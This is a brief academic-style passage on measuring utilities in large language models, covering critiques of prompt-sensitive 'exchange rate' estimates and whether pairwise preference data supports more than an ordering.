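With a slope of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 between the intercepts, which is moderate on a scale from −3 to 3, becomes a factor of ten. *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, an online critique, argues that such estimates vary greatly with the wording of the prompt, and that models may have interpreted some questions very differently from how the researchers intended. They may, for example, have treated the options as statements they might hear rather than outcomes they could bring about. Held-out accuracy can't rule this out, because a model that consistently misreads the question is just as predictable as one that reads it correctly.

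Sriraman and Block argue that if pairwise comparisons are the only access anyone has to a reward, it's unclear whether any meaningful numerical reward exists beyond the order. If none exists, the spacing of learned utilities can't be right or wrong. This argument is strong when the choices are nearly free of noise, as they are at a sampling temperature of 0, but weaker when other kinds of evidence are available. Win rates and lotteries are separate ways of measuring the gaps between outcomes, and they need not agree. If they gave the same spacing for a model, up to a shift and a scale, it would be reasonable to think that the numbers describe more than an order. The lottery results of Mazeika and colleagues give this partial support, since they show that the discrepancy shrinks in more capable models, but not that it disappears.
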